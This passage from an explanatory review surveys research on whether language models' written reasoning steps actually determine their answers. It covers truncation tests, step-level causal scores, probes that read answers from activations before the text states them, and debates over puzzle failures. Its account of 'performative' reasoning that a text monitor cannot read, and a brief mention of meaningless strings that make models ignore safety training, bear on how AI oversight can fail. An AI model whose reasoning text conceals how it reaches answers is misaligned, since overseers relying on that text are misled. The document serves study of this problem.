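In one test, each trace was cut off after every sentence in turn, and the model had to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all of them, the later sentences did not affect the answer. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the tested model continued from there. The last two columns of the table give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all positions in the trace.

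| Questions | Right without steps (%) | Right with steps (%) | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

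The model's answers depended on its steps for algebra but hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could answer without them. How much the answers depended on the steps was not closely related to how much the steps improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, the steps changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

One published example shows that an answer can depend on steps that do not support it. In the problem, 30% of Huhulians own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the nearest option, although 7.2% is slightly nearer. The mistake clearly affected the answer, but the altered steps do not lead to 4.67%.

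Two further tests checked for other ways the text might help. Replacing the steps with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, as in the earlier experiment by Wei and colleagues. Paraphrasing the steps left accuracy about the same, so the original wording probably contained no hidden information that was useful to the model.

To compare model sizes with less computation, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model's answer with the whole trace differed from its answer without any. On seven of the eight sets of questions, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one, and on six of them it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from writing steps. They suggest that a large model can often answer without steps, while a very small one cannot yet use them well.

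One experiment tested this with addition problems and controlled the difficulty by varying how many numbers the model had to add. Larger models changed their answers less often, and every model changed its answer less often on easier sums. This is good evidence that the answer depends less on the steps when the question is easier for the model.

The comparison between sizes is still rough. It counts every changed answer, including those from a model that gives two options similar probabilities and would switch between them given almost any text. It also treats the trace as a whole, so it cannot identify which steps mattered.

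### A score for each step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measure the effect of single steps with a True Thinking Score. Let *q* be the question, *C* the steps before the one being tested, *s* the tested step, and *y* the answer the model gives after its complete trace. A program makes altered versions *C*′ and *s*′ by raising or lowering the numbers in them by up to 3. If the tested step contains no numbers, the program deletes it. The program then adds the words "The final result is" and records the probability the model assigns to *y*.

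The score comes from the average treatment effect, a standard measure in statistics that subtracts the outcome without a treatment from the outcome with it. Here the treatment is the intact step. The program measures its effect twice, first with the earlier steps intact and then with them altered:

*N* = P(*y* | *q*, *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *q*, *C*, *s*′)

*S* = P(*y* | *q*, *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *q*, *C*′, *s*′)

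*N* measures whether the answer needs the step when everything before it is in order. *S* measures whether the step can bring the model back to its answer when the earlier steps are wrong. The True Thinking Score is half the sum of their sizes:

TTS = (|*N*| + |*S*|) / 2.

The formula ignores the signs because a step that pushes the model away from its answer has also affected the computation.

One problem asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. A model might write "2 cans of 3 make 6", then "5 + 6 = 11", then "Check: 11 − 5 = 6". The table gives invented probabilities for the answer 11.

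| Tested step | Earlier steps intact, step intact | Earlier steps intact, step altered | Earlier steps altered, step intact | Both altered | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 6 = 11 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.340 |
| Check: 11 − 5 = 6 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.004 |

For the addition, *N* is 0.08, because the model can redo the sum from "2 cans of 3 make 6". *S* is 0.60, because a correct addition step can restore the right answer when the earlier line gives the wrong number of balls. A test that used *N* alone would have missed most of the step's influence. The check has almost no effect in either setting, even when it is right and the earlier steps are wrong.

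Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. Their revised 2026 version covers eleven open models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. On the MATH collection of competition problems, they report these shares:

| Model | Parameters | Steps at or below 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | nearly 60% |
| Nemotron3-Super | 120 billion | nearly 30% |
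| Kimi-K2.6 | about 1 trillion | about 35% |

Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps than the 4- and 27-billion-parameter ones. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text, the average step scored about 0.03 on harder competition problems. In that model, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7, so a few steps had most of the measured influence.

A second experiment suggests that the chosen limit of 0.005 is not too high. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations on steps with high scores and on steps that scored zero. Adding the difference to the activations of a step that the model had been ignoring could make the model follow it. The effect nearly vanished when the "high" group came from steps that scored below 0.03, so the model seems to process those steps much like steps that score zero.

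Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super's traces preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. The researchers then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on shortened traces. They report that its reasoning became 66% shorter, but their table shows a one-third reduction, from 732 to 488 tokens, with accuracy unchanged at 88%.

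A low score has more than one possible cause. In one published example, the program alters a check in a trigonometry problem, changing a 1 to a 4 and squares to other powers. The model's confidence hardly changes. The model may not have used the check, or it may have detected that the altered line made no sense.

### Deleting steps, and the problem of redundancy

A simpler test needs no access to probabilities. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete one sentence of a trace at a time and ask the model for the answer again. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. They also present each sentence alone with the question. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that, presented this way, lead the model to the original answer. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

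The table shows some of the results for judging whether movie reviews are positive or negative and for GSM8K. The first row averages six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Reviews: necessity (%) | Reviews: sufficiency (%) | GSM8K: necessity (%) | GSM8K: sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small models | 8 | 76 | 55 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
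| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Deleting a sentence from the small models' reasoning rarely changed their judgments of reviews, but more than half of the deletions changed their answers to arithmetic problems. This fits the results of Lanham and colleagues, since a model can judge most reviews without step-by-step reasoning.

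Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps, mainly because o4-mini and the DeepSeek-R1 models score so high. But the figures for o4-mini are hard to believe. In the sufficiency test, the model still sees the whole review and there are only two possible answers, so random guessing would match the original answer half the time. Yet o4-mini matched it in 1.6% of cases, most likely because the program usually failed to get a readable answer.

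The same fault may affect other rows. In many of them the two percentages add up to about 100, as would happen if a fixed share of replies were readable and matched the original answer, whatever sentences the prompt contained. The program that reads the answers had already caused one such error, and correcting it lowered Claude Opus's necessity on a set of news articles from 73% to 3.5%. The small models' GSM8K figures do not follow this pattern and look more like a real effect. Their answers stayed the same 45% of the time with one sentence missing and 14% with only one sentence left.

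Low necessity is also ambiguous, because another step may carry the same information. In the knights-and-knaves puzzle, B's statement alone shows that A is a knight, and so does supposing that A is a knave and reaching a contradiction. If a trace contains both arguments, removing any one step leaves the other argument intact for the model to use. Every step then has a necessity of zero, even if the model took its answer entirely from the trace. A closing line that states the answer has a similar effect, because the model can copy it whatever else is missing.

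Basu and Chakraborty answer this objection with a calculation that reverses an inequality. If a trace contains *k* independent arguments, each sufficient by itself, deleting one step disrupts at most one of them, so they put the necessity at no more than 1/*k*. By their reasoning, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on reviews would require at least 1,000 separate arguments, which is absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/*k*, then *k* is at most 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum number of arguments, not the minimum. Two complete arguments are enough to reduce the necessity to zero.

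An experiment with invented reviews suggests that redundancy among reasoning steps affects how often deleting one changes the answer. When a review contained a single clue to its sentiment, deleting a sentence of the trace changed 8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers, 3% of Claude Opus's and 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's. When the review praised one thing and criticized another, the shares were 28%, 35% and 30%. Steps about conflicting clues cannot replace each other as easily, but mixed reviews are also harder to judge without a trace, so redundancy may not explain the whole increase.

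The True Thinking Score avoids part of this problem. The model has to answer immediately after the tested step, so later steps cannot substitute for it, and altering the earlier steps makes them poor substitutes. However, the model can still work out the answer again from the question.

### Asking what answer a finished trace gives

Another approach keeps the trace unchanged and has the model answer again. *TrAC* adds "The final answer is" to the finished steps and lets the same model write at most 16 more tokens. In the paper's invented algebra example, the steps lead to 10 but the model first answers 8. Its second answer is 10.

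Across models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics problems, the second answer matched the first for 87.6% of right answers but only 24.7% of wrong ones. If every mismatch meant that the steps did not support the answer, this would be true of about three quarters of the wrong answers. On Lin and colleagues' exam questions, a judge found mismatches in only 9 to 30% of the small models' wrong answers.

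The pooled figure combines very different results. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, Qwen3-8B gave 30.7% right answers, and its two answers matched 67.4% of the time. Even if every right answer matched, at least 53% of the wrong ones must have matched too. Mismatches were about as common when the model always chose the most likely token, so random sampling does not explain them. The short limit may explain some, since a model that has not settled on an answer by the end of its trace may need more room to reach one.

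The model also receives the question again, and this alone accounts for part of the result. The study uses the second answer, and the model's confidence in it, to predict whether the first answer was right. It measures success by the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. This value was 0.834 with the finished trace and 0.734 with the question alone. A second answer therefore reflects what the model can work out quickly as well as what the trace supports.

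The test is cleaner when the model reading the steps cannot solve the problem itself. In *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three stronger models wrote reasoning traces and four weaker models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, received them. The contrast was clearest on the zebra puzzles of ZebraLogic. Without help, the weaker models solved 8% (Qwen3-0.6B), 10% (SmolLM3-3B), 25% (an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) and 62% (Qwen3-1.7B) of the puzzles, while the stronger models solved 80 to 96%. With complete traces, the weaker models came within 3.6 percentage points of the stronger ones on average.

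Cheng and colleagues then divided each trace into ten parts and revealed them to the receiver one after another. The receiver had to answer at once in one condition and could continue reasoning in the other. They recorded when it first gave the right answer and whether the trace had already stated that answer in full.

| Questions | Right before the trace states the answer: answering at once (%) | Right before the trace states the answer: continuing to reason (%) |
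|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 5.5 | 88.1 |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1 | 77.1 |

On AIME, receivers that had to answer at once mostly succeeded only after the answer appeared in the trace, by copying it. On ZebraLogic they often succeeded earlier, but by then the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the entries in the solution. A list of correct entries with no reasons would probably have helped them just as much. So if another model answers correctly when given a complete trace, that is weak evidence that the trace's steps support the answer.

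Receivers that continued reasoning gave more informative results. On ZebraLogic, they first succeeded when the trace contained only 37.7% of the entries. On AIME, the researchers examined 494 cases in which a receiver failed without the trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet contain the answer. The partial trace supplied an approach, such as a useful equation or division into cases, in 235 cases and intermediate results in 234. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 they checked. Steps from one model can thus help another model reason, even if the first model did not need them.

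The results differed again on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When receivers had to answer immediately, 64.4% of their first right answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers could already give many of these answers without the trace, so their success often had little to do with it.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

If a model can answer before it reasons, its activations may contain the answer early on. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for it in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a trace. A probe predicts it from the model's activations. Forced answering stops the trace and prompts the model to choose. A monitor, which is another language model, reads only the text so far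 and reports which answer, if any, the text indicates.

If the probe can predict the answer after a few sentences but the monitor cannot until near the end, the model keeps deliberating in its text after its activations already point to one answer. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They measure it by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rises over the trace. A value near 0 means the two rise together.

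| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier, mostly recall) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easy questions, the probe predicted the answer accurately almost from the start, and predictions from the text became as accurate later. On the hard questions, both began near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved together. The contrast between easy and hard questions is weaker for GPT-OSS, whose value on hard questions is still about half its value on easy ones.

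Some of the text on easy questions was genuine reasoning. Changes of direction, such as retracting an earlier claim, occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. But much of the text was not needed for the answer. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

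The study also compared DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its text, using only the easier questions because the hard ones were too difficult for the small models. At the start of the trace, the probe predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar to one another.

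The answer can be present in a model's activations before the first reasoning step. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the activations at the last token before the trace to predict the model's final answer. On most tasks, the probes scored above 0.9, where guessing would score 0.5.

A successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for example, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to name the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. A probe of the model's activations identified the nesting depth with 82% accuracy, yet the model solved none of the problems.

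Cox and colleagues therefore also shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associated with the other answer. The model's final answer flipped in more than half of the cases. Shifts in unrelated directions had much less effect, so the early signal helps determine the answer, at least in many cases.

When these shifts led to a wrong answer, the trace failed in one of two ways. Some traces had correct premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them, which the study calls non-entailment. Others had invented, false premises, which it calls confabulation. Non-entailment resembles the contradicted trace of the knights-and-knaves puzzle. A confabulated trace may still support its answer, since a reader who accepts the invented premises could reach it. An answer that forms before the steps can therefore lead to either kind of failure.

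### Errors that make the model more confident

Ye and colleagues also measured dependence in three small models. For each trace they calculated a margin, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that different models are comparable. They then corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and calculated the margin again. Their measure is the loss as a percentage of the original margin:

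NLDD = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|.

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the result is −50. In PrOntoQA, a data set of short proofs about invented categories, a corruption might change "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus".

| Model | PrOntoQA: right answers (%) | PrOntoQA: loss of margin (%) | GSM8K: right answers (%) | GSM8K: loss of margin (%) |
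|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 100 | 84.3 | 100 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 20.6 | 100 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | −52.5 | 100 | 61.5 |

All three models were similar in size and nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, but the corruption removed most of one model's margin and increased another's by half. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's steps on this task only rationalize an answer it has already computed.

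The design does not isolate the effect of the corrupted step, because it compares a complete trace with one that is both corrupted and shorter. On GSM8K, the cut removes the final result, so a large loss of accuracy is unsurprising whatever the error. A small loss can mean that the steps before the error were already enough, as the study acknowledges. The models could generate only 10 to 30 new tokens, which suggests that they read prepared traces and supplied just the answer. If so, the results would describe how models use steps given to them, which may differ from how they use their own.

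The study also reports a "reasoning horizon" at 70 to 85% of the trace, after which steps contribute little or do harm, but the values in its table range from 63% to 100%. For two of the three models on PrOntoQA, the horizon is the last of the 16 steps.

### A sound derivation that the model did not need

A model that can answer the two-islander puzzle without writing out steps can still write the sound trace. Its answer then depends little on the trace, but the trace is still a proof. Similarly, a correct chain of categories from Gemma on PrOntoQA supports its conclusion even if Gemma could have reached that conclusion without the chain.

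The idle trace gives the same result in these tests, since altering "Knights tell the truth and knaves lie" would hardly change an answer that the model already has. A causal score near zero therefore cannot distinguish a proof from a set of empty remarks. The two properties can combine in four ways:

| | The steps support the answer | The steps do not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on them | a derivation that the model follows | the Huhulian trace, where 6% leads to 4.67% |
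| The answer does not depend on them | the sound trace for a familiar puzzle | the idle trace for a familiar puzzle |

Valid steps that support the answer are enough for a reader who wants to check whether it is right, because the reader can verify the argument without knowing how the model reached its conclusion. A reader who wants to predict how the model will behave on another problem needs to know whether the model used the argument. If the model memorized the answer to a puzzle, for example, a sound proof gives little reason to expect it to solve an altered version.

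High causal use is limited evidence that the steps support the answer, because a model can depend on a trace for something other than its argument, even when the answer is stable. The models trained on traces from the wrong maze did better than models without traces, although nothing in those steps supported their plans.

### Why studies disagree about size

Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the steps as models grew beyond 13 billion parameters. The results of Boppana and colleagues are consistent with this, since larger models had an answer available earlier. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, which seems to be the opposite trend. Basu and Chakraborty found no effect of size.

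Part of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Removing the whole trace tests whether the model needs any of it, while the True Thinking Score measures how influence on the answer is spread across the steps. Suppose two models each need five steps to solve a problem, but one writes 10 steps and the other writes 50. Then 50% of the first model's steps and 90% of the second's are decorative, but both models would fail without their traces. If smaller models repeat themselves more, they can have a larger share of decorative steps than larger models and still depend more on the trace as a whole.

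The difficulty of the questions probably explains more than model size does. In a fixed set of questions, more are easy for a larger model, and on the addition problems, models rely less on their steps when the sums are easier. Ability matters even between models of similar size. Before fine-tuning by Swaroop and colleagues, Mistral-7B solved far fewer GSM8K problems than Qwen3-8B, but the share of its steps that affected the answer was nearly twice as large. Unstable answers may explain part of that difference.

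Training complicates comparisons between model families. Kimi-K2.6 has about eight times as many parameters as Nemotron3-Super but a somewhat larger share of decorative steps. Total parameter counts can also mislead, because Qwen3.6-35B, the model with nearly 60%, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. Its small active size, its training, or the length of its traces could explain its result, and the published scores do not separate these effects.

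A small model's answer probably depends most on the steps when the model can solve the question with them but not without them. On easier questions, it already has the answer without the steps. On much harder ones, the steps may still change its answer without making it right more often, as they did for the small models of 2023.

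## Arguments over whether written steps are inference or imitation

Researchers who accept the same measurements still disagree about what written steps are. Some hold that a trace is text the model has learned to produce, with no meaning a reader can rely on. Others hold that the steps do part of the computation, even when their wording misleads. More optimistic researchers hold that steps fail to support answers mainly because the model is too weak for the task or the test is unfair, so the problem should fade as models improve. These views concern partly different questions, so evidence for one often doesn't count against another.

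### Traces as learned text

The fullest case against relying on what traces mean comes from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* Much of their evidence comes from their own group's studies of mazes and question answering. Their argument rests on four premises:

- Training usually rewards only the answer, so it puts no direct pressure on the steps to be true.
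- Where a program can check the steps, valid steps and right answers are only loosely related.
- Models trained on irrelevant or incorrect traces often do as well as models trained on correct ones.
- The traces that teach a model best are the ones people find hardest to follow.

They conclude that any readable meaning in a trace may be a "fortuitous coincidence", left over from the human text in the training data. Users should therefore judge an answer by checking it directly.

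The premises are mostly true, but they support a weaker conclusion. Rewarding correct answers can still improve the steps a model needs to reach them, and valid traces and correct answers were closely related on familiar mazes. Success with irrelevant traces doesn't show that models trained on meaningful traces ignore them. A trace can also support its answer even if its length makes it tiring to read.

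Bhupatiraju could usually predict how Qwen3-4B's answer would change when he altered the facts behind a step. This is also direct evidence against coincidence, because he could not have made these predictions if the meaning of the steps had nothing to do with how the model used them.

Kambhampati and colleagues make a similar argument about the word "aha", which DeepSeek's researchers took as a sign of sudden insight in their model R1. They object that the model has no internal state that could undergo such a change, and that each run differs from the last only in having one more token to read. But a model's activations do change as it writes, and Boppana and colleagues found changes of direction in the text almost only in responses where the activations also shifted. The model's design therefore doesn't rule out an internal change behind an "aha", though there may be none in a particular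 trace.

Their central question is whether "the prompt plus intermediate tokens" leads logically to the solution. This is close to asking whether the steps support the answer, but including the whole prompt makes the test too easy to pass, because a puzzle's clues imply its answer whatever the steps contain.

As an alternative explanation, which they call speculative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some text *A* that makes a right answer more likely:

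P(right answer | *T* + *A*) > P(right answer | *T*).

This formula doesn't require *A* to make sense. People have found meaningless strings that get models to ignore their safety training, so text can affect a model's output without making sense. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Kambhampati compared the process to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. But the formula also holds when *A* is a sound proof that the model follows, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

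The practical advice is better supported than the theory. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could not check a model's answers. Seeing the trace, or a summary of it, made them more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence also supports the narrower claim in the group's conclusion, that traces can have a readable meaning but don't have to.

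### Extra tokens as computation

Writing before answering can help a model by storing intermediate results in the text, or by giving the model more positions at which to compute. In the second case, the text doesn't need to contain any intermediate results.

Suppose a model has to apply 100 operations to a number, each depending on the last result. Its fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in a single run, but it can write down each result and continue from there in the next run, so a longer trace allows more operations in succession.

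A row of dots can't do this, because the next dot is the same whatever the model has just computed. Dots do provide extra positions where the model can carry out separate calculations in parallel, but they don't allow a longer sequence of calculations that build on each other. The extra positions help with problems that divide into independent parts. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a list of ten add up to zero, a model can check the 120 possible triples in parallel and then combine the results.

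Quanta Magazine cites a 2024 experiment, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, in which dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The models needed special training to use the dots, which explains why Wei and colleagues and Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from them in models without such training. William Merrill, who worked on the experiment, told the magazine that nothing guarantees a chain of thought is meaningful.

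If steps help mainly by storing intermediate results, they should help most on tasks that have such results. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this by combining results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 data sets. Written steps gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, they made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations, which a program built for the purpose did better.

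This pattern fits the idea that steps store results, but it could also arise because worked solutions are common in mathematical text, giving models more good examples to imitate there. The analysis covers models from before developers routinely trained them to write long traces, so its figures are out of date even if the pattern still holds.

Written steps can help a model compute an answer without supporting that answer. A trace that states a needed result in plain words will usually also help a reader, but text that only gives the model room for more computation may not inform the reader at all.

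### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Optimists point out that reasoning breaks down near the limit of a model's ability, and that stronger models reach this limit on harder problems than weaker ones do. Some tests also count practical obstacles or impossible tasks as failures of reasoning. If these factors explain most failures, steps that do not support the answer are a temporary weakness rather than a feature of how models work.

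The best-known test of this view is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple. The researchers gave large models the four puzzles that Mannem and colleagues later used: Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. A simulator replayed every move. The researchers took 25 samples for each model and puzzle size and allowed most models up to 64,000 tokens.

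On the smallest puzzles, models that didn't write long traces matched or outperformed models that did. Long traces helped on medium puzzles. Beyond a certain puzzle size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero, which the researchers called a collapse. Near that size, the models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The simulator also checked the candidate solutions in the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On easy puzzles, the model often stated a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually reached the correct solution late, and on the hardest it never found one. The paper therefore contains some evidence about steps, but the dispute has been almost entirely about answers. A model that fails a large puzzle may still have written steps that lead to its wrong answer.

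### Output limits

A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that models were stopping because the answers were too long to write out. One model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But at about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. He suggests they misjudged their limits.

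In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first illegal move comes too early for a shortage of tokens at the end of an answer to explain it. With eight disks, it came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks.

To shorten each answer, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule, much as GPT-2 did in Blocks World. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for a complete solution, and they never ran out. Answer length therefore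 does not explain why the models of 2025 had difficulty with about eight disks.

It is less clear whether "collapse" is the right name. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models solved the puzzle at each size in *Lost in Context*. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated accuracy of a hypothetical model that gets 0.15% of its moves wrong at every puzzle size.

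| Model | 5 disks, 31 moves (%) | 7 disks, 127 moves (%) | 8 disks, 255 moves (%) | 10 disks, 1,023 moves (%) | 12 disks, 4,095 moves (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 52 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 60 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 96 | 66 | 34 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98 | 74 | 41 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 82 | 55 | 16 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 99 | 83 | 61 | 22 | 4 |
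| Constant error rate of 0.15% | 95 | 83 | 68 | 22 | 0.2 |

The imaginary model closely resembles o4-mini up to 10 disks. A small, steady error rate can therefore cause a steep drop in accuracy, without any sudden loss of ability, in a puzzle whose solution doubles in length with each added disk. The figures are approximate, since some, such as 98%, are impossible with the 30 problems per size that the paper describes.

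A steady error rate doesn't fully explain these failures. With a steady rate, the first mistake would come after about the same number of moves on average, regardless of the number of disks. But in the Apple experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. Traces also get shorter near the point of failure, which suggests that models sometimes stop before working through the whole problem.

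Igbinedion and colleagues looked for such cases by having language models search the traces for remarks that the answer would be too long to write. They found such remarks in 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. The Apple researchers studied these two models most closely, so Lawsen's objection had some basis. But the remarks appeared in only 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures and 5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and those models failed large puzzles too.

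A remark about length also doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle. Some of the remarks were correct. By the paper's figures, Claude needs about 25 tokens per move, so 12 disks would take about 102,000 tokens, more than its limit of 64,000. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on correct traces without such remarks. With seven disks, the share of its traces that contained them fell from 63% to 34%, but its accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7% (from one to two of 30 problems), so most of its failures at that size had another cause.

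### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a few trials. He takes this as proof that the models understand the puzzle. But the program is a standard textbook example, so a model could write it from memory.

The Apple researchers put the solution method in the prompt so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The result was the same for Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. Both results suggest that these models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

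*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) supports this explanation. In its tests, models had the plan and the knowledge they needed, but their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. Models made more mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes. Using a larger model did not remove this effect, but writing a reasoning trace reduced it.

Whether carrying out a procedure counts as reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined. The definition makes no difference to a reader who wants to use the steps, because a long trace can follow the right method and still contain a false step that the rest depends on.

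### The unsolvable puzzles

The objection about River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original Apple paper included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. The revised version keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs.

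Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the test using only puzzles that have a solution, and their results reversed the original pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

The large puzzles are easier than they look. With a boat for four, two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, so partners always stay together. Repeating this moves 100 pairs across in 197 trips. With a boat for three, no such simple pattern exists, and the model has to search. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning it requires.

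Shojaee and colleagues point out that their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 trips and does have a solution. That result holds for the models they tested, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the failure was a limit of particular models.

### The same puzzles in 2026

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. Three of the puzzles come from the Apple paper:

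| Puzzle | Result |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models solved levels 1 and 2; at level 4, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed |
| Checkers Jumping | Several models collapsed at level 2 and all by levels 5 to 6; GPT-5 Pro lasted longest |
| River Crossing | GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable throughout; the others often collapsed from level 2 |

Newer models got further on all three puzzles, but no model was best on all of them. GPT-5 Pro did well at River Crossing but failed a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that DeepSeek V3.2 could solve. This pattern fits differences in training better than steady growth in a general ability.

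The results don't settle the argument about output limits. In this study, a collapse means that the model gave no complete, readable solution within its token budget, which could happen because it couldn't find one or because it stopped early. The program that checks Checkers Jumping solutions also accepts jumps over a piece of the same color, which the rules forbid, so some solutions counted as correct may be invalid.

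Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. He gave no test results, and said it would be interesting to repeat the experiments.

OpenAI's models have also proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and OpenAI (2026) published a computer-checkable version of the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The strongest models can therefore write valid arguments, but this does not show whether a small model's trace supports its answer. Even for the strongest models, a finished proof is different from the trace that came before it, and OpenAI does not publish its models' original traces.

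### From small models to large ones

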